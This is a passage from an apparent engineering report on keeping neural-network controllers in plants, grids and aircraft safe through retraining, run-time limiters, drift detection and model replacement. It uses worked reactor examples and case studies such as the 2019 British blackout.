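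Certifying a region of weights can still require a large sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify accuracy on a set of test examples, and must allow for the chance that those examples are unrepresentative. By their formula, 10,000 examples require an allowance of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for recognising digits, but it is more than a thousand times too large to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

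### When evidence from the old version still counts

Adding the old version's trials to the new version's assumes that retraining did no harm, which is what the new trials are supposed to test. Suppose the old network passed 300,000 trials and the new one has passed 30,000. Treating them as 330,000 trials of one controller would suggest a failure rate below 1 in 110,000. But if retraining had raised the rate to 1 in 20,000, the new network would still have a 22% chance of passing its 30,000 trials.

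A practical advantage of bounded updates is that earlier test results remain valid when an update cannot affect them. Moving the alert threshold does not invalidate any test of the coolant flow, because the network commands the same flow as before. Correcting a sensor's offset does not invalidate these tests either, provided that the corrected readings are accurate.

After changing a network's weights, engineers need a reason to believe that the new network behaves like the old one. Differential verification can provide one by analysing the difference between the two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses it to prove that a smaller version of a network is equivalent to the original over large parts of the input space. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses parts of an old safety proof after engineers have rounded a network's weights or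 removed some of its units. These methods suit updates that are meant to leave behaviour unchanged. Retraining is normally meant to change behaviour, so engineers could at most prove that the new network matches the old one in conditions where the old one already performed well.

Engineers can also reuse some simulated trials. If the new network gives exactly the same commands throughout an old trial, with the same starting conditions and disturbances, the outcome must be the same, so they need to simulate only the trials in which a command differs. But fine-tuning usually changes every command slightly, so this rarely saves any work unless the plant keeps the old network for most conditions and uses the new one only where the old one did badly. Trials that never reach those conditions would then remain valid. The plant would also have to test the handover between the two networks, because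 switching between controllers that are each stable can make a control loop unstable.

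## Limiting the controller's output instead of its updates

Proving that each new network is safe takes a lot of work. Engineers can instead let the network change freely and have an independent run-time limiter block or replace its unsafe commands. The limiter stays fixed, so they don't have to verify it again each time the network changes. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), this also lets the limiter's designers focus on safety while the main controller optimises performance. The difficulty is deciding which commands are unsafe.

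### When a clamp is enough

The simplest limiter is a clamp, which holds a command within a fixed range. The reactor network already has one, which keeps its coolant flow between 40 and 60 litres a minute.

Suppose the reactor must stay below 165 °C. At the current feed rate, it needs 52 litres of coolant a minute to hold its temperature steady, and each litre below that raises the temperature by 0.1 °C a minute. If a badly retrained network commands 40 litres a minute when the reactor is at 155 °C, the clamp lets the command through because 40 is within the allowed range. The temperature then rises by 1.2 °C a minute and passes the limit in just over eight minutes.

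Raising the minimum to 52 litres a minute would prevent this but overcool the reactor at lower feed rates. If the reactor needed only 44 litres a minute, it would cool by 0.8 °C a minute. The reaction could then slow down, and unreacted feed could build up and might later react all at once.

A clamp works well when the command almost directly determines the quantity being limited. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes using a clamp on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, to keep the force on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured force still passed the limits by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model used. The clamp could not limit altitude, because a command that is harmless in level flight can be fatal in a low dive. Reactor temperature is more like altitude, since it depends on past commands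 as well as the present one.

### A backup controller and a switching rule

The Simplex arrangement adds a simple, trusted backup controller and a monitor that controls when the system switches to it. One of its original purposes was to let engineers update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

For the reactor, the backup could command the full 60 litres a minute, which lowers the temperature by 0.8 °C a minute. The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for this to work. Suppose it checks the temperature every 30 seconds, and a change in flow takes two minutes to affect the reactor. If the network is commanding 40 litres a minute, the temperature can keep rising for 2.5 minutes after it reaches the switching point, which adds 3 °C. With another 1 °C allowed for sensor error, the monitor must switch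 at 161 °C.

This calculation assumes the network gives the worst command in its range, so it holds whatever the network's weights are. This is the strongest argument for allowing unrestricted updates to the network when a limiter bounds its output.

The safe switching temperature depends on how much cooling the reactor can need. If engineers can show only that it never needs more than 56 litres a minute, the monitor must switch at 160 °C, which gives the network less freedom. If the reactor can need more than 60, no switching temperature is safe. A fixed limiter can also become outdated, as a locked model can, because deposits in the cooling pipes could reduce the heat each litre removes. If each litre removes 15% less, the full flow of 60 litres a minute removes only as much heat as 51 did before and cannot stop the temperature from rising, so again no switching temperature is safe.

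Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to restore some of the lost freedom. Their system chooses among several backups and, as conditions change, recalculates the region from which a backup can recover. In tests of path following for mobile robots, it stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults. But a limiter that adapts is harder to verify than one with a single threshold.

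### Filters that change commands gradually

A barrier-function filter corrects a command only as much as necessary, instead of handing control to a backup. It uses a number h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the reactor, h can be 165 minus the temperature. The filter lets h shrink only at a rate proportional to its current size:

dh/dt ≥ −0.1h

The gap to the limit can then close by at most about 10% a minute, so the temperature can approach 165 °C but not pass it. Each litre a minute of flow below 52 makes the temperature rise by 0.1 °C a minute, so the rule requires a flow of at least 52 − h litres a minute. The table shows what happens if the network always outputs 45 litres a minute.

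| Temperature | Minimum flow under the rule | Flow sent to the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 150 °C | 37 | 45 |
| 155 °C | 42 | 45 |
| 160 °C | 47 | 47 |
| 165 °C | 52 | 52 |

The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the reactor actually needs 56 litres a minute, this filter lets the temperature settle at 169 °C. The example also ignores the two-minute delay, which a real filter would have to handle by predicting the temperature.

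Singletary and colleagues used prediction to keep the X-62A within its altitude limits and stop it from crossing a virtual boundary. Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin during the turn. As that margin shrinks, the filter blends more of the backup command into the pilot's.

In September 2024 the filter completed all 14 planned tests over five flights. Pilots tried to break the limits, which included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary, but it bounced gently when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter intervened fairly far above the lower one. The lead author runs a company that develops this technology. The filter supervised human pilots in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with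 Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter around a neural-network controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### How a bad update changes the accident rate

Behind the limiter, the reactor's safety instrumented system could have its own temperature sensor and shut off the feed if the reactor gets too hot, whatever the network commands. Each time the controller fails in a way that requires this system to act, it places a demand on it. If demands are infrequent and the two systems fail independently, then:

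accidents per year = demands per year × chance that the safety system fails on a demand

If a safety system fails on 1 demand in 100 and the network fails dangerously once in 10 years, there is an accident once in 1,000 years. A bad update that raises the network's dangerous failures to one a year raises accidents to one in 100 years. The safety system would then have to be ten times as reliable to bring accidents back down to one in 1,000 years.

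The same thing happens in a more detailed calculation in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020), for a vessel that could overfill and burst. The control loop fails once every ten years on average, and the company will accept one death in a million years from this hazard. After allowing for a relief valve and other factors, Beedle finds that the safety system may fail on at most 1 demand in 120. If the control loop failed once a year, the same calculation would allow only about 1 failure in 1,020 demands, which would raise the required integrity level from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

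Beedle considers 0.1 failures a year pessimistic for most control loops, since a site with 200 loops would then have a dangerous failure every few weeks. An existing safety system may therefore tolerate a somewhat worse controller. But that experience comes from conventional loops, so it is weak evidence of how often a newly retrained network will fail.

The simple multiplication is also unreliable when demands are frequent. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats a safety system as low-demand only if it has to act no more than once a year. If a very bad update caused a demand every week, multiplying would give an accident about every two years. If the safety system fails only through hidden breakdowns that a yearly test would find, accidents would happen closer to once every 50 years, because that is how often the system breaks down. If it fails because some events develop too fast for it,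 the two-year figure could be right.

A run-time limiter can reduce the number of demands on the safety system. If it catches nine out of ten of the network's dangerous failures, a network that fails every year places a demand on the safety system once in 10 years, and the accident rate returns to one in 1,000 years. However, the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) limits the risk reduction engineers can claim from a control-system layer that does not meet its safety standards to less than tenfold. To claim a tenfold reduction or more, they would have to build the limiter to those standards.

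IEC also requires plants to check whether the real demand rate matches the one they assumed. This check is a useful but slow test of an updated controller. A network that fails dangerously once a year on average has a 92% chance of getting through its first month without such a failure. If the plant retrains it monthly, each bad version will probably be replaced before anyone notices a problem.

### Daily retraining in cooling systems

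Google's cooling systems provide some of the best evidence on how frequent updates work behind fixed checks. After using AI for cooling recommendations for two years, the company let it control the cooling in several data centres directly in 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how neural networks used thousands of sensor readings to choose new actions every five minutes. The local control system then checked each action against its own limits. Operators could return to the old rule-based control at any time, and the system did so automatically if the AI broke a safety limit.

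Energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes later tests of a related system, which DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane ran at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The engineers retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far. In three-month trials, the system used 9% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other.

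The AI had to stay within 59 limits on its actions, such as the range of a chiller's set point. The software guaranteed this by discarding any action that would break them. There were also 24 limits on outcomes, such as water temperatures, but the system relied on the networks' predictions to meet these, so retraining could change how well it did so. It met them most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

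Other safeguards worked independently of the networks. The building's control system checked each action and could modify it. If the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or found no permitted action, the rule-based controller took over until a person switched the AI back on.

These results are encouraging for frequent updates, but the systems could tolerate small violations that might be unacceptable in a chemical reactor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes the building trials as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

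### AI pilots behind an old safety system

The X-62A is a more dangerous test of this approach. The aircraft's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, the Air Force did not change this system when it upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run machine-learning models.

That December, AI agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports that engineers could switch agents within minutes, and that one team updated its agents with flight data and flew them again within hours. An official on that team credited the safety system's design. The related dogfighting programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Its engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, as Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF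 Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

The flights show that a fixed safety system can make rapid updates practical, but safety pilots were also on board and could disengage the AI, though they never had to during the dogfights. Even if none of the 21 flights had a dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about one in seven flights, at 95% confidence, and that is if we treat the many versions of the software as one.

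### Shared sensors and unlisted hazards

A limiter may fail at the same time as the controller if both use the same sensor. If the reactor's temperature sensor reads 5 °C too low, the network supplies too little coolant and the monitor does not switch until the reactor's true temperature is 166 °C.

Even a small overlap can make accidents much more frequent. Suppose the network fails dangerously once in 10 years, and 5% of those failures come from a sensor fault that also disables the safety system. The plant can then expect an accident about once in 170 years, instead of once in 1,000 without the overlap. IEC therefore restricts sharing a device if its failure would both cause a demand on the safety system and prevent it from responding. Two sensors of the same make may not be enough, since they can have the same defect. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or ways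 of sensing to reduce such common faults.

Separate sensors can still cause trouble if they disagree. At one of the cooling sites, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main water supply. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at 45 °F, the upper limit. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same command would have produced water at 47 °F until the AI adapted.

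Hazards that nobody listed are harder to deal with. A limiter that checks only for high temperature would not stop a network from overcooling the reactor and letting unreacted feed build up. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise a bad situation but struggled to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, leaving the AI with no permitted action.

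Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the network close to familiar operating conditions, as Google did, and by testing each new version for unusual behaviour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using Simplex alongside testing and verification, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is infeasible. On that view, a limiter reduces the consequences of a bad update, but engineers still need to test each update.

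### The risks of unnecessary interventions

A limiter can also act when nothing is wrong. Each unnecessary shutdown loses production and leads to another start-up, when operators are more likely to make mistakes. In Beedle's example, one start-up adds a tenth as much risk as a year of possible control-loop failures, so ten unnecessary shutdowns a year would add as much risk as the control loop itself.

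Responses that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. If many vessels release pressure at once, for instance, they may overload the flare that burns off the gas. The IEC requires designers to identify such combinations and to set a maximum rate of false trips. Gradual filters may avoid some shutdowns, but Jäger and colleagues warn that these filters can cause chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth.

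### Limiters on a power grid

A reactor usually has a known safe state, with the feed off and the coolant on, although HSE notes that emergency cooling depends on utilities such as electricity. A grid has no equivalent, since switching it off causes the blackout the limiter is supposed to prevent. Returning to conventional control is a better fallback, but only if the conventional controller can handle the state the AI left the grid in.

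*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a learned controller with a fixed safety shield in simulation. The shield quickly simulates the result of each action the controller proposes and rejects those that look unsafe. Malik found that methods focused only on safety were too conservative, while a simpler learned controller performed poorly when the grid was under stress. Rejecting an action may also be unsafe, because an overloaded line can trip while the controller does nothing.

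Barrier-function filters are meant to keep the grid away from such emergencies. Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, designed one that adjusts commands to keep frequency and voltage within their limits. They calculated all the states that two standard model grids could reach under a defined set of disturbances, and showed that the filter kept the grids safe. The proof assumes that the grid's equations change smoothly, so it does not apply when a relay trips or equipment reaches a hard limit. The filter might prevent the first trip in a cascade, but the proof does not cover what happens after one.

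Grid operators in the United States, Britain and Australia are considering such filters for renewable generators and other small power sources, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025). The operators may be unable to verify every new controller themselves, and manufacturers may not want to disclose how their controllers work. But researchers don't yet know how much the filters would restrict services such as frequency support. A filter that limits a battery's output to protect the local voltage could hold back power that the wider grid needs after a power station fails.

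## What a model loses when it is not retrained

A limiter can keep a controller safe without keeping it accurate. If nobody updates the model behind the limiter, the model's commands can get steadily worse as the plant changes, and the limiter then has to intervene more often. The loss from barring retraining depends on what has changed and whether staff can correct for it by changing a setting.

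### Three causes of drift

Drift can come from a change in the model's inputs, in how the plant responds, or in what the plant is for. Machine-learning researchers usually call a change in the inputs data drift and a change in the relation between inputs and outputs concept drift.

Recalibrating with an offset can correct a replacement sensor that reads 0.6 °C too high, as in the earlier example, but it doesn't help when the readings are accurate and the coolant is colder than any in the training data. The network then needs training on data from colder coolant, or the plant needs a fallback for such days.

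Deposits in the cooling pipes reduce the heat that each litre of coolant removes. If the loss were 10% at every flow, an engineer could multiply each flow command by 1.11 and leave the model's weights unchanged. In practice the loss tends to be greater at high flow. Suppose it is 4% at a low feed rate, 8% at a medium one and 12% at a high one, and the engineer chooses 1.087, the factor that suits the medium rate. The table gives flows in litres a minute.

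| Feed rate | Flow before the deposits | Flow needed now | Flow with one correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44 | 45.8 | 47.8 |
| Medium | 48 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| High | 52 | 59.1 | 56.5 |

At the high feed rate, the reactor gets 2.6 litres a minute less coolant than it needs and warms by about 0.2 °C a minute. Multiplying the network's command by 1.136 would prevent that but would overcool the reactor at the low rate. Engineers could approve a separate factor for each feed rate, which would work here. But deposits can also slow the reactor's response, and the network needs new weights to issue commands earlier, because a correction factor changes only their size. A long list of correction factors also becomes a small model that needs similar testing.

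A new product or a new power line changes what the model is needed for. If a reactor has to make a product that reacts at 140 °C instead of 155 °C, the network probably needs new weights and perhaps new inputs. The plant's hazard analysis is also out of date, so any sensible policy would require a full review. Checking the network's accuracy may not reveal the problem, because the network can still be accurate at a task the plant no longer does. Settings can become outdated in the same way, as happened with the relay that started the 1965 blackout.

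### Comparisons on plant data

*Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lost by staying locked over four years. The researchers trained eight forecasting models on 2020 data from a district heating network in Munich, which supplies a growing group of buildings. The models then predicted each day's heat demand, hour by hour, from 2021 to 2024. The researchers kept one version of each model locked and retrained the other from scratch on the previous year's data whenever a statistical test detected drift. The table gives the average root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily, as a percentage of average demand.

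| Year | Locked since 2020 | Retrained after drift | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 4.4% |
| 2022 | 19.6% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 22.9% | 19.7% | 13.9% |
| 2024 | 20.7% | 16.9% | 18.4% |

The benefit of retraining grew every year, but it varied a lot between models. Over the four years, retraining cut the error of one decision-tree model from 30.0% to 19.3%, while two of the eight models got worse. The models received the actual weather instead of a forecast, so errors in real use would be larger.

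Two models with locked weights, TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2, did better than all the retrained ones. Both are general-purpose forecasting models that take recent history as an input, in this case the previous 12 weeks. Chronos-2 had an error of 12.5% in 2024, although nobody had trained it on Munich's data. Such models would comply with a ban on retraining because their weights stay fixed, yet their forecasts would still adapt to the plant. Reviewers could test only a tiny share of the histories the model might receive, since 12 weeks of hourly demand is 2,016 numbers.

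The same study offers indirect evidence on recalibration. Without changing these two models' weights, the researchers added a correction to their forecasts, calculated from the previous week's errors. This cut short-term error by about 2% for one model and 5% for the other. Part of the gain may come from the correction's finer time steps (15 minutes instead of an hour), so the result is weak evidence that recalibration can deal with drift.

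Results from other plants are harder to interpret. In *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on January data to predict a pressure drop in the exhaust system of a 660 MW coal-fired power station. Between 7 and 10 April, the networks' daily error exceeded twice its original test level three times in a row. They then compared three ways of fine-tuning the networks, using batches of five or eight days of data.

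| Method | Error after update, five-day batches | Error after update, eight-day batches |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| All layers | 0.067 | 0.038 |
| Several networks combined | 0.056 | 0.065 |

The original test error was about 0.038 in both cases, so the best update restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The best method depended on the batch size. The paper recommends combining networks for five-day batches, but its own error figures don't support this. The interval between readings also changed from ten minutes in January to eight in April, so the power station may not have caused all of the failure.

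*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026) reports tests of networks that predict five chemical properties of the product at a Chinese plant that fuses iron ore into lumps for blast furnaces. The researchers trained the networks on 1,500 production cycles of about two hours each and tested them on the next 783. A network that they fine-tuned after drift had an average error of 1.18%, compared with 2.25% for a different network with fixed weights. When they shuffled the records to remove most of the drift, the errors were 1.09% and 1.65%, so about half of the original gap reflects the choice of network. The researchers also tested the better network with its weights locked. It did about as well as the fine-tuned version at first, then fell behind as drift built up. Even the fine-tuned version predicted iron content less accurately than a constant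 guess at the average would have.

Retraining can also make almost no difference. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) tested weekly and monthly retraining of models that bid in Germany's market for reserve power, which grid operators use to balance supply and demand. With retraining, some models earned slightly more and others slightly less. The test period was only a seventh of the data, so retraining added little new information.

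All these studies tested models on real data recorded earlier, and none of the models controlled equipment. A 10% larger forecasting error may make a heating company waste some fuel, but the studies don't show how much more often a drifting controller would endanger a reactor.

### The controller at ENEOS

The distillation column at ENEOS Materials is a better guide to how long an AI controller can stay useful. After the 35-day trial in early 2022, the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new version of the model that went into use that April. To make control more stable, Yokogawa had modified the model using data on how the AI behaved in operation. Plant staff later said they were building another version and could go straight back to the current one if the new one didn't work.

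However, in its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa listed as a benefit that "the same AI control model could remain in use" after modifications to the plant. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) also reports that the model resumed after a shutdown without retraining. Perhaps the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it to improve it. It is also unclear whether the April version had new weights or only different settings.

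The column's record is still encouraging for the use of models that rarely change. Over about a year, the AI kept control stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. Staff said it kept the liquid level within 5% of the target, and they hoped to reduce that to 2%. But without a dated list of versions, the four years of routine service can't be counted as a test of one locked model. The AI also controls only two valves, and seasonal changes are easier to prepare for than a new feedstock.

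More plants will soon have to decide how to update such controllers. In October 2025 Yokogawa announced that several of its AI control agents had begun operating at a major Aramco gas facility. On 19 November 2026 it began selling a version of its CENTUM plant control system with AI functions as standard, as announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

### Detecting drift without the right answers

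The most direct way to detect drift is to compare a model's predictions with what happened. But the ore plant has to wait for laboratory results, and some outcomes never become known. If the reactor network's risk score triggers an alert and operators add coolant, nobody finds out whether the reactor would have overheated without it.

Engineers can monitor the inputs for drift instead. The software in the ore study compares the last five production cycles with the five before the latest drift-triggered update, and calculates a number that grows as the two sets of readings diverge. It fine-tunes only the last layer if the drift is small, but can change every weight if the drift is severe. Detecting drift requires no laboratory results, although fine-tuning still relies on older ones.

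Inputs can change without making a model less accurate. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined fraud records in which 190 of 428 input quantities had shifted, but found no consistent fall in accuracy. Monitoring inputs can also miss a real change, because deposits can build up in a reactor's pipes while each reading stays within its usual range. Multiplying the coolant's flow by its rise in temperature would help detect them, because the result indicates how much heat the coolant carries away. If that figure has fallen since last year under the same conditions, deposits are a likely cause, and engineers can investigate before the reactor overheats.

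Any detector also has to trade false alarms against delay. One rule of thumb in *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), a paper on models that estimate hard-to-measure quantities in industrial plants, is to retrain when a warning measure stays above its threshold for several periods in a row. Suppose a healthy model's daily error exceeds the threshold on 5% of days and a drifted model's on 50%, independently each day.

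| Rule for raising the alarm | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting drift |
|---|---|---|
| One day above the threshold | 20 days | 2 days |
| Three days in a row | 23 years | 14 days |

In practice, errors tend to persist from day to day, so false alarms would be more common than this under the three-day rule. The ore researchers faced the same trade-off when they chose how many cycles to compare. With a short window, the software updated the network too often, and with a long one it responded late. A plant could use both rules, carrying out an inspection after one bad day and starting work on a new version after three in a row.

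### What retraining can lose

Retraining can remove abilities that the plant rarely needs. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then trained it to add two. It soon got most of the earlier sums wrong. The fine-tuned networks described earlier similarly lost the ability to cross a grid safely. Both experiments were small, and Ashraf and colleagues mention the risk at the power station without measuring it.

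The choice of training data can make forgetting more likely. Spoek and colleagues retrained on the previous year's data, which is reasonable for heat demand, but if a reactor last overheated three years ago, a model retrained this way would have no examples of overheating in its training data. The ore researchers kept up to 800 old samples for fine-tuning, but the software selected those most similar to current conditions, which would tend to leave out emergencies. They also removed start-ups and shutdowns from the data. Small datasets increase the risk of forgetting, because new records then have more influence on the retrained model, as *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025) points out. A plant can reduce the risk by keeping a permanent library of real and simulated emergencies, using some to train every version and reserving others for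 testing.

A model can also learn a false relationship from data that its own actions have shaped. Suppose an unusually reactive feed makes the reactor produce more heat. The network raises the coolant flow from 50 to 55 litres a minute, but the temperature still climbs from 155 °C to 156 °C. The records then show a hotter reactor when there is more coolant, so a model trained on them without a measure of the feed's reactivity could learn that coolant heats the reactor.

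The best evidence of this effect comes from a 2023 study in medicine. Akhil Vaid and colleagues used intensive-care records to simulate what happens when doctors act on a model's warnings and save some of the patients. Those patients appear in the new data as people who looked very ill but survived. Retraining the model on this data made it worse at predicting which patients were in danger of dying. Engineers can limit the problem by deliberately varying the coolant flow slightly, within safe limits, to measure its effect. They can also train the model on a simulator, as ENEOS did, if the simulator is accurate.

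Frequent retraining can also hide a slow fault. Suppose a monitoring model predicts how much coolant a reactor should need, and an alarm sounds if the actual flow is 4 litres a minute higher. The reactor needs 52 litres a minute at first, and deposits add half a litre each month. With a locked model, the alarm sounds after eight months, when the flow reaches 56 litres. If engineers retrain the model every month on the latest data, the gap between predicted and actual flow never gets much above half a litre, so the alarm stays silent. After 16 months the reactor needs 60 litres a minute, the most the cooling system can supply.

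Something similar happened in the building-cooling trials, where the AI adjusted to two mismatched sensors and made the mismatch harder to notice. It could also happen at the power station, where the pressure drop that the model predicts can rise when ash clogs the equipment. Ashraf and colleagues don't report a blockage, but a system that retrains whenever its predictions are wrong could learn to treat one as normal. Keeping the original model running as a reference, with no control over the plant, would help staff notice such changes.

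### Planned replacement or updating in the field

These risks are reasons to review each new version carefully, but they don't make an old version safe. A plant could replace its model on a schedule, with a full review each time, or it could let staff or software retrain the model in the field whenever it drifts.

Scheduled retraining may lose less than one would expect. Dasari compared it with triggered retraining in several thousand computer experiments. The models stayed locked between retrainings, and each had a fixed number of retrainings. When conditions changed suddenly or gradually, scheduled retraining was about 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate on artificial data. Triggers based on errors used up most of their retrainings on random noise before the real change, and a statistical detector missed gradual drift. Triggered retraining did better only when conditions alternated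 between two states. None of the data came from industrial control, and the software was given the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which would often be impossible in a plant.

The Munich data support the same conclusion. In a separate test, Spoek and colleagues trained the same eight models on data from 2023 and kept them locked throughout 2024. The published errors for these models average 17.5%, compared with 20.7% for the models locked since 2020 and 16.9% for those retrained after drift. Replacing the models once a year would therefore have achieved about five-sixths of the reduction in error that retraining after drift achieved in 2024. Retraining all eight models took about three minutes, so nearly all the work of a planned replacement would be in the review.

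A slow review reduces that benefit, because the old model stays in service until the new one is ready. In Dasari's experiments, the number of retrainings roughly halved when preparing a version took longer than the interval between planned retrainings. A plant whose reviews take six months can't replace its model every three months unless it reviews several versions at once.

Yearly replacement would also be too slow for a sudden failure like the one at the power station. Until the model is replaced, a plant needs a safe fallback, such as conventional control or a lower feed rate. If it has none, the case for an approved way to retrain quickly is much stronger. Field updating also makes more sense for a heat-demand forecast, where a bad version does little harm and its errors show up the next day, than for a reactor controller whose worst mistakes may not appear for years.

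ENEOS develops a new version while the current one runs, and keeps the current one as a fallback. This suits planned replacement well, but the fallback has to match the current plant. If technicians clean the cooling pipes during a shutdown, a network trained while the pipes were dirty will command too much coolant when it returns to service.

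## Accidents and outages linked to software and settings changes

A rule that limits updates can prevent harm by stopping a bad change or cause harm by delaying a good one. Seven cases from power grids, aircraft and computing are documented well enough to consider which effect a bounded-updates rule would have had. Only one involves machine learning, and the problem in that case came from a list of model inputs rather than retraining.

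### A wind farm waiting for its update

Lightning struck a transmission line in Hertfordshire, England, at 16:52 on 9 August 2019. Relays correctly cleared the fault in less than 80 milliseconds, but Britain then lost at least 1,480 MW of generation in about a second. According to Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020), 737 MW came from the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm, 244 MW from a steam turbine at Little Barford power station and at least 500 MW from small local generators. The system operator had about 1,000 MW in reserve. As more generators dropped out, the grid's frequency fell from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment cut off more than a million customers to stop the fall. The system was back to normal within 45 minutes.

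The turbine at Little Barford shut down because its speed sensors disagreed, and nobody established why they did. At Hornsea, the turbine controllers reacted wrongly to a change in voltage, and the wind farm's output became unstable. Its operator, Ørsted, had already run simulations with the equipment manufacturer that showed problems with voltage control at the full planned output of 1,200 MW. The manufacturer had proposed a software update, which Ørsted planned to install on 13 August but installed on 10 August, the day after the blackout.

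The Hornsea wind farm was still undergoing compliance checks. Ørsted had held 14 meetings with the system operator, National Grid ESO, and submitted simulations of how the wind farm would respond to faults. The appendices to the operator's technical report list voltage tests completed at 20% of capacity and others still to be done at 100%. Ofgem found that the operator had relied heavily on Ørsted's own certification, and that Ørsted had not told the operator about problems that had appeared in simulations.

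A bounded-updates rule would not have prevented the failure, because the fault was in software the wind farm already had. The rule would have sent the manufacturer's fix, which was new software, to a full review. A slower review would have made no difference on 9 August, because the fix was not due for another four days. But it would have left the wind farm shut down, or exposed to the same fault, for longer afterwards.

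Ofgem criticised the operator for letting Hornsea reconnect before anyone had finished analysing the cause. Temporarily limiting output would have been one way to wait safely for an update, but the limit would have been hard to choose. The wind farm failed at 799 MW, but the simulations had predicted trouble only at 1,200 MW, so a cap of 1,000 MW would have seemed prudent.

### Approved settings that nobody installed

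In 2019, some small generators in Britain disconnected because of settings that should have changed years earlier. A small generator usually has a relay that switches it off if the grid frequency drops too far. From August 2010, Britain's rules for generators above 5 MW allowed this relay to be set as low as 47 Hz. But more than 200 MW of small generation disconnected in 2019 when the frequency reached 49 Hz. The frequency never fell below 48.8 Hz, so a generator with its relay set to 47 Hz would have stayed on.

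Ofgem thought some owners might never have made the change. It also had information that some generators contained settings chosen by the manufacturer that neither the owner nor the local network company could see, so owners couldn't make sure those settings stayed within approved limits.

Lowering a trip level from 49 Hz to 47 Hz, a value experts have already studied, is a good example of a bounded update. But permitting such changes doesn't ensure that anyone makes them, and these generators had the same weakness as the relay that started the 1965 blackout. Owners also need a deadline and a way to prove they have met it.

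### A safety improvement that stranded trains

The drop in frequency also stopped commuter trains around London, although their overhead lines still had power. The trains were Siemens Class 700 and Class 717 models, whose software disconnected the motors when the supply fell below 49 Hz. Other trains on the same lines kept running.

Drivers could restart the system in about ten minutes on trains with software version 3.25, but trains with version 3.27 stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop. According to the train operator's account, which National Grid ESO published, about 60 trains were affected. Drivers restarted 27 of them and about 30 needed a technician, but only 17 technicians were available at first. Passengers had to leave 23 trains, some of them between stations.

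Siemens had meant the new version to make the trains safer. A driver who restarted a train without knowing why it had stopped might restore power to a damaged component and start a fire. Version 3.27 therefore took away the driver's ability to clear certain lock-outs. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), Siemens put low supply frequency on the list of conditions that needed a technician, and later accepted that it did not belong there. (The regulator counts 22 such trains in one passage and 30 in another.)

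The mistake is easier to see for a fleet than for one train. If faults inside the trains locked out 1% of a 60-train fleet each day, a technician would be needed about every two days. But a low supply frequency affects every train at once. The regulator concluded that nobody appeared to have given weight to such fleet-wide disruption when choosing the conditions.

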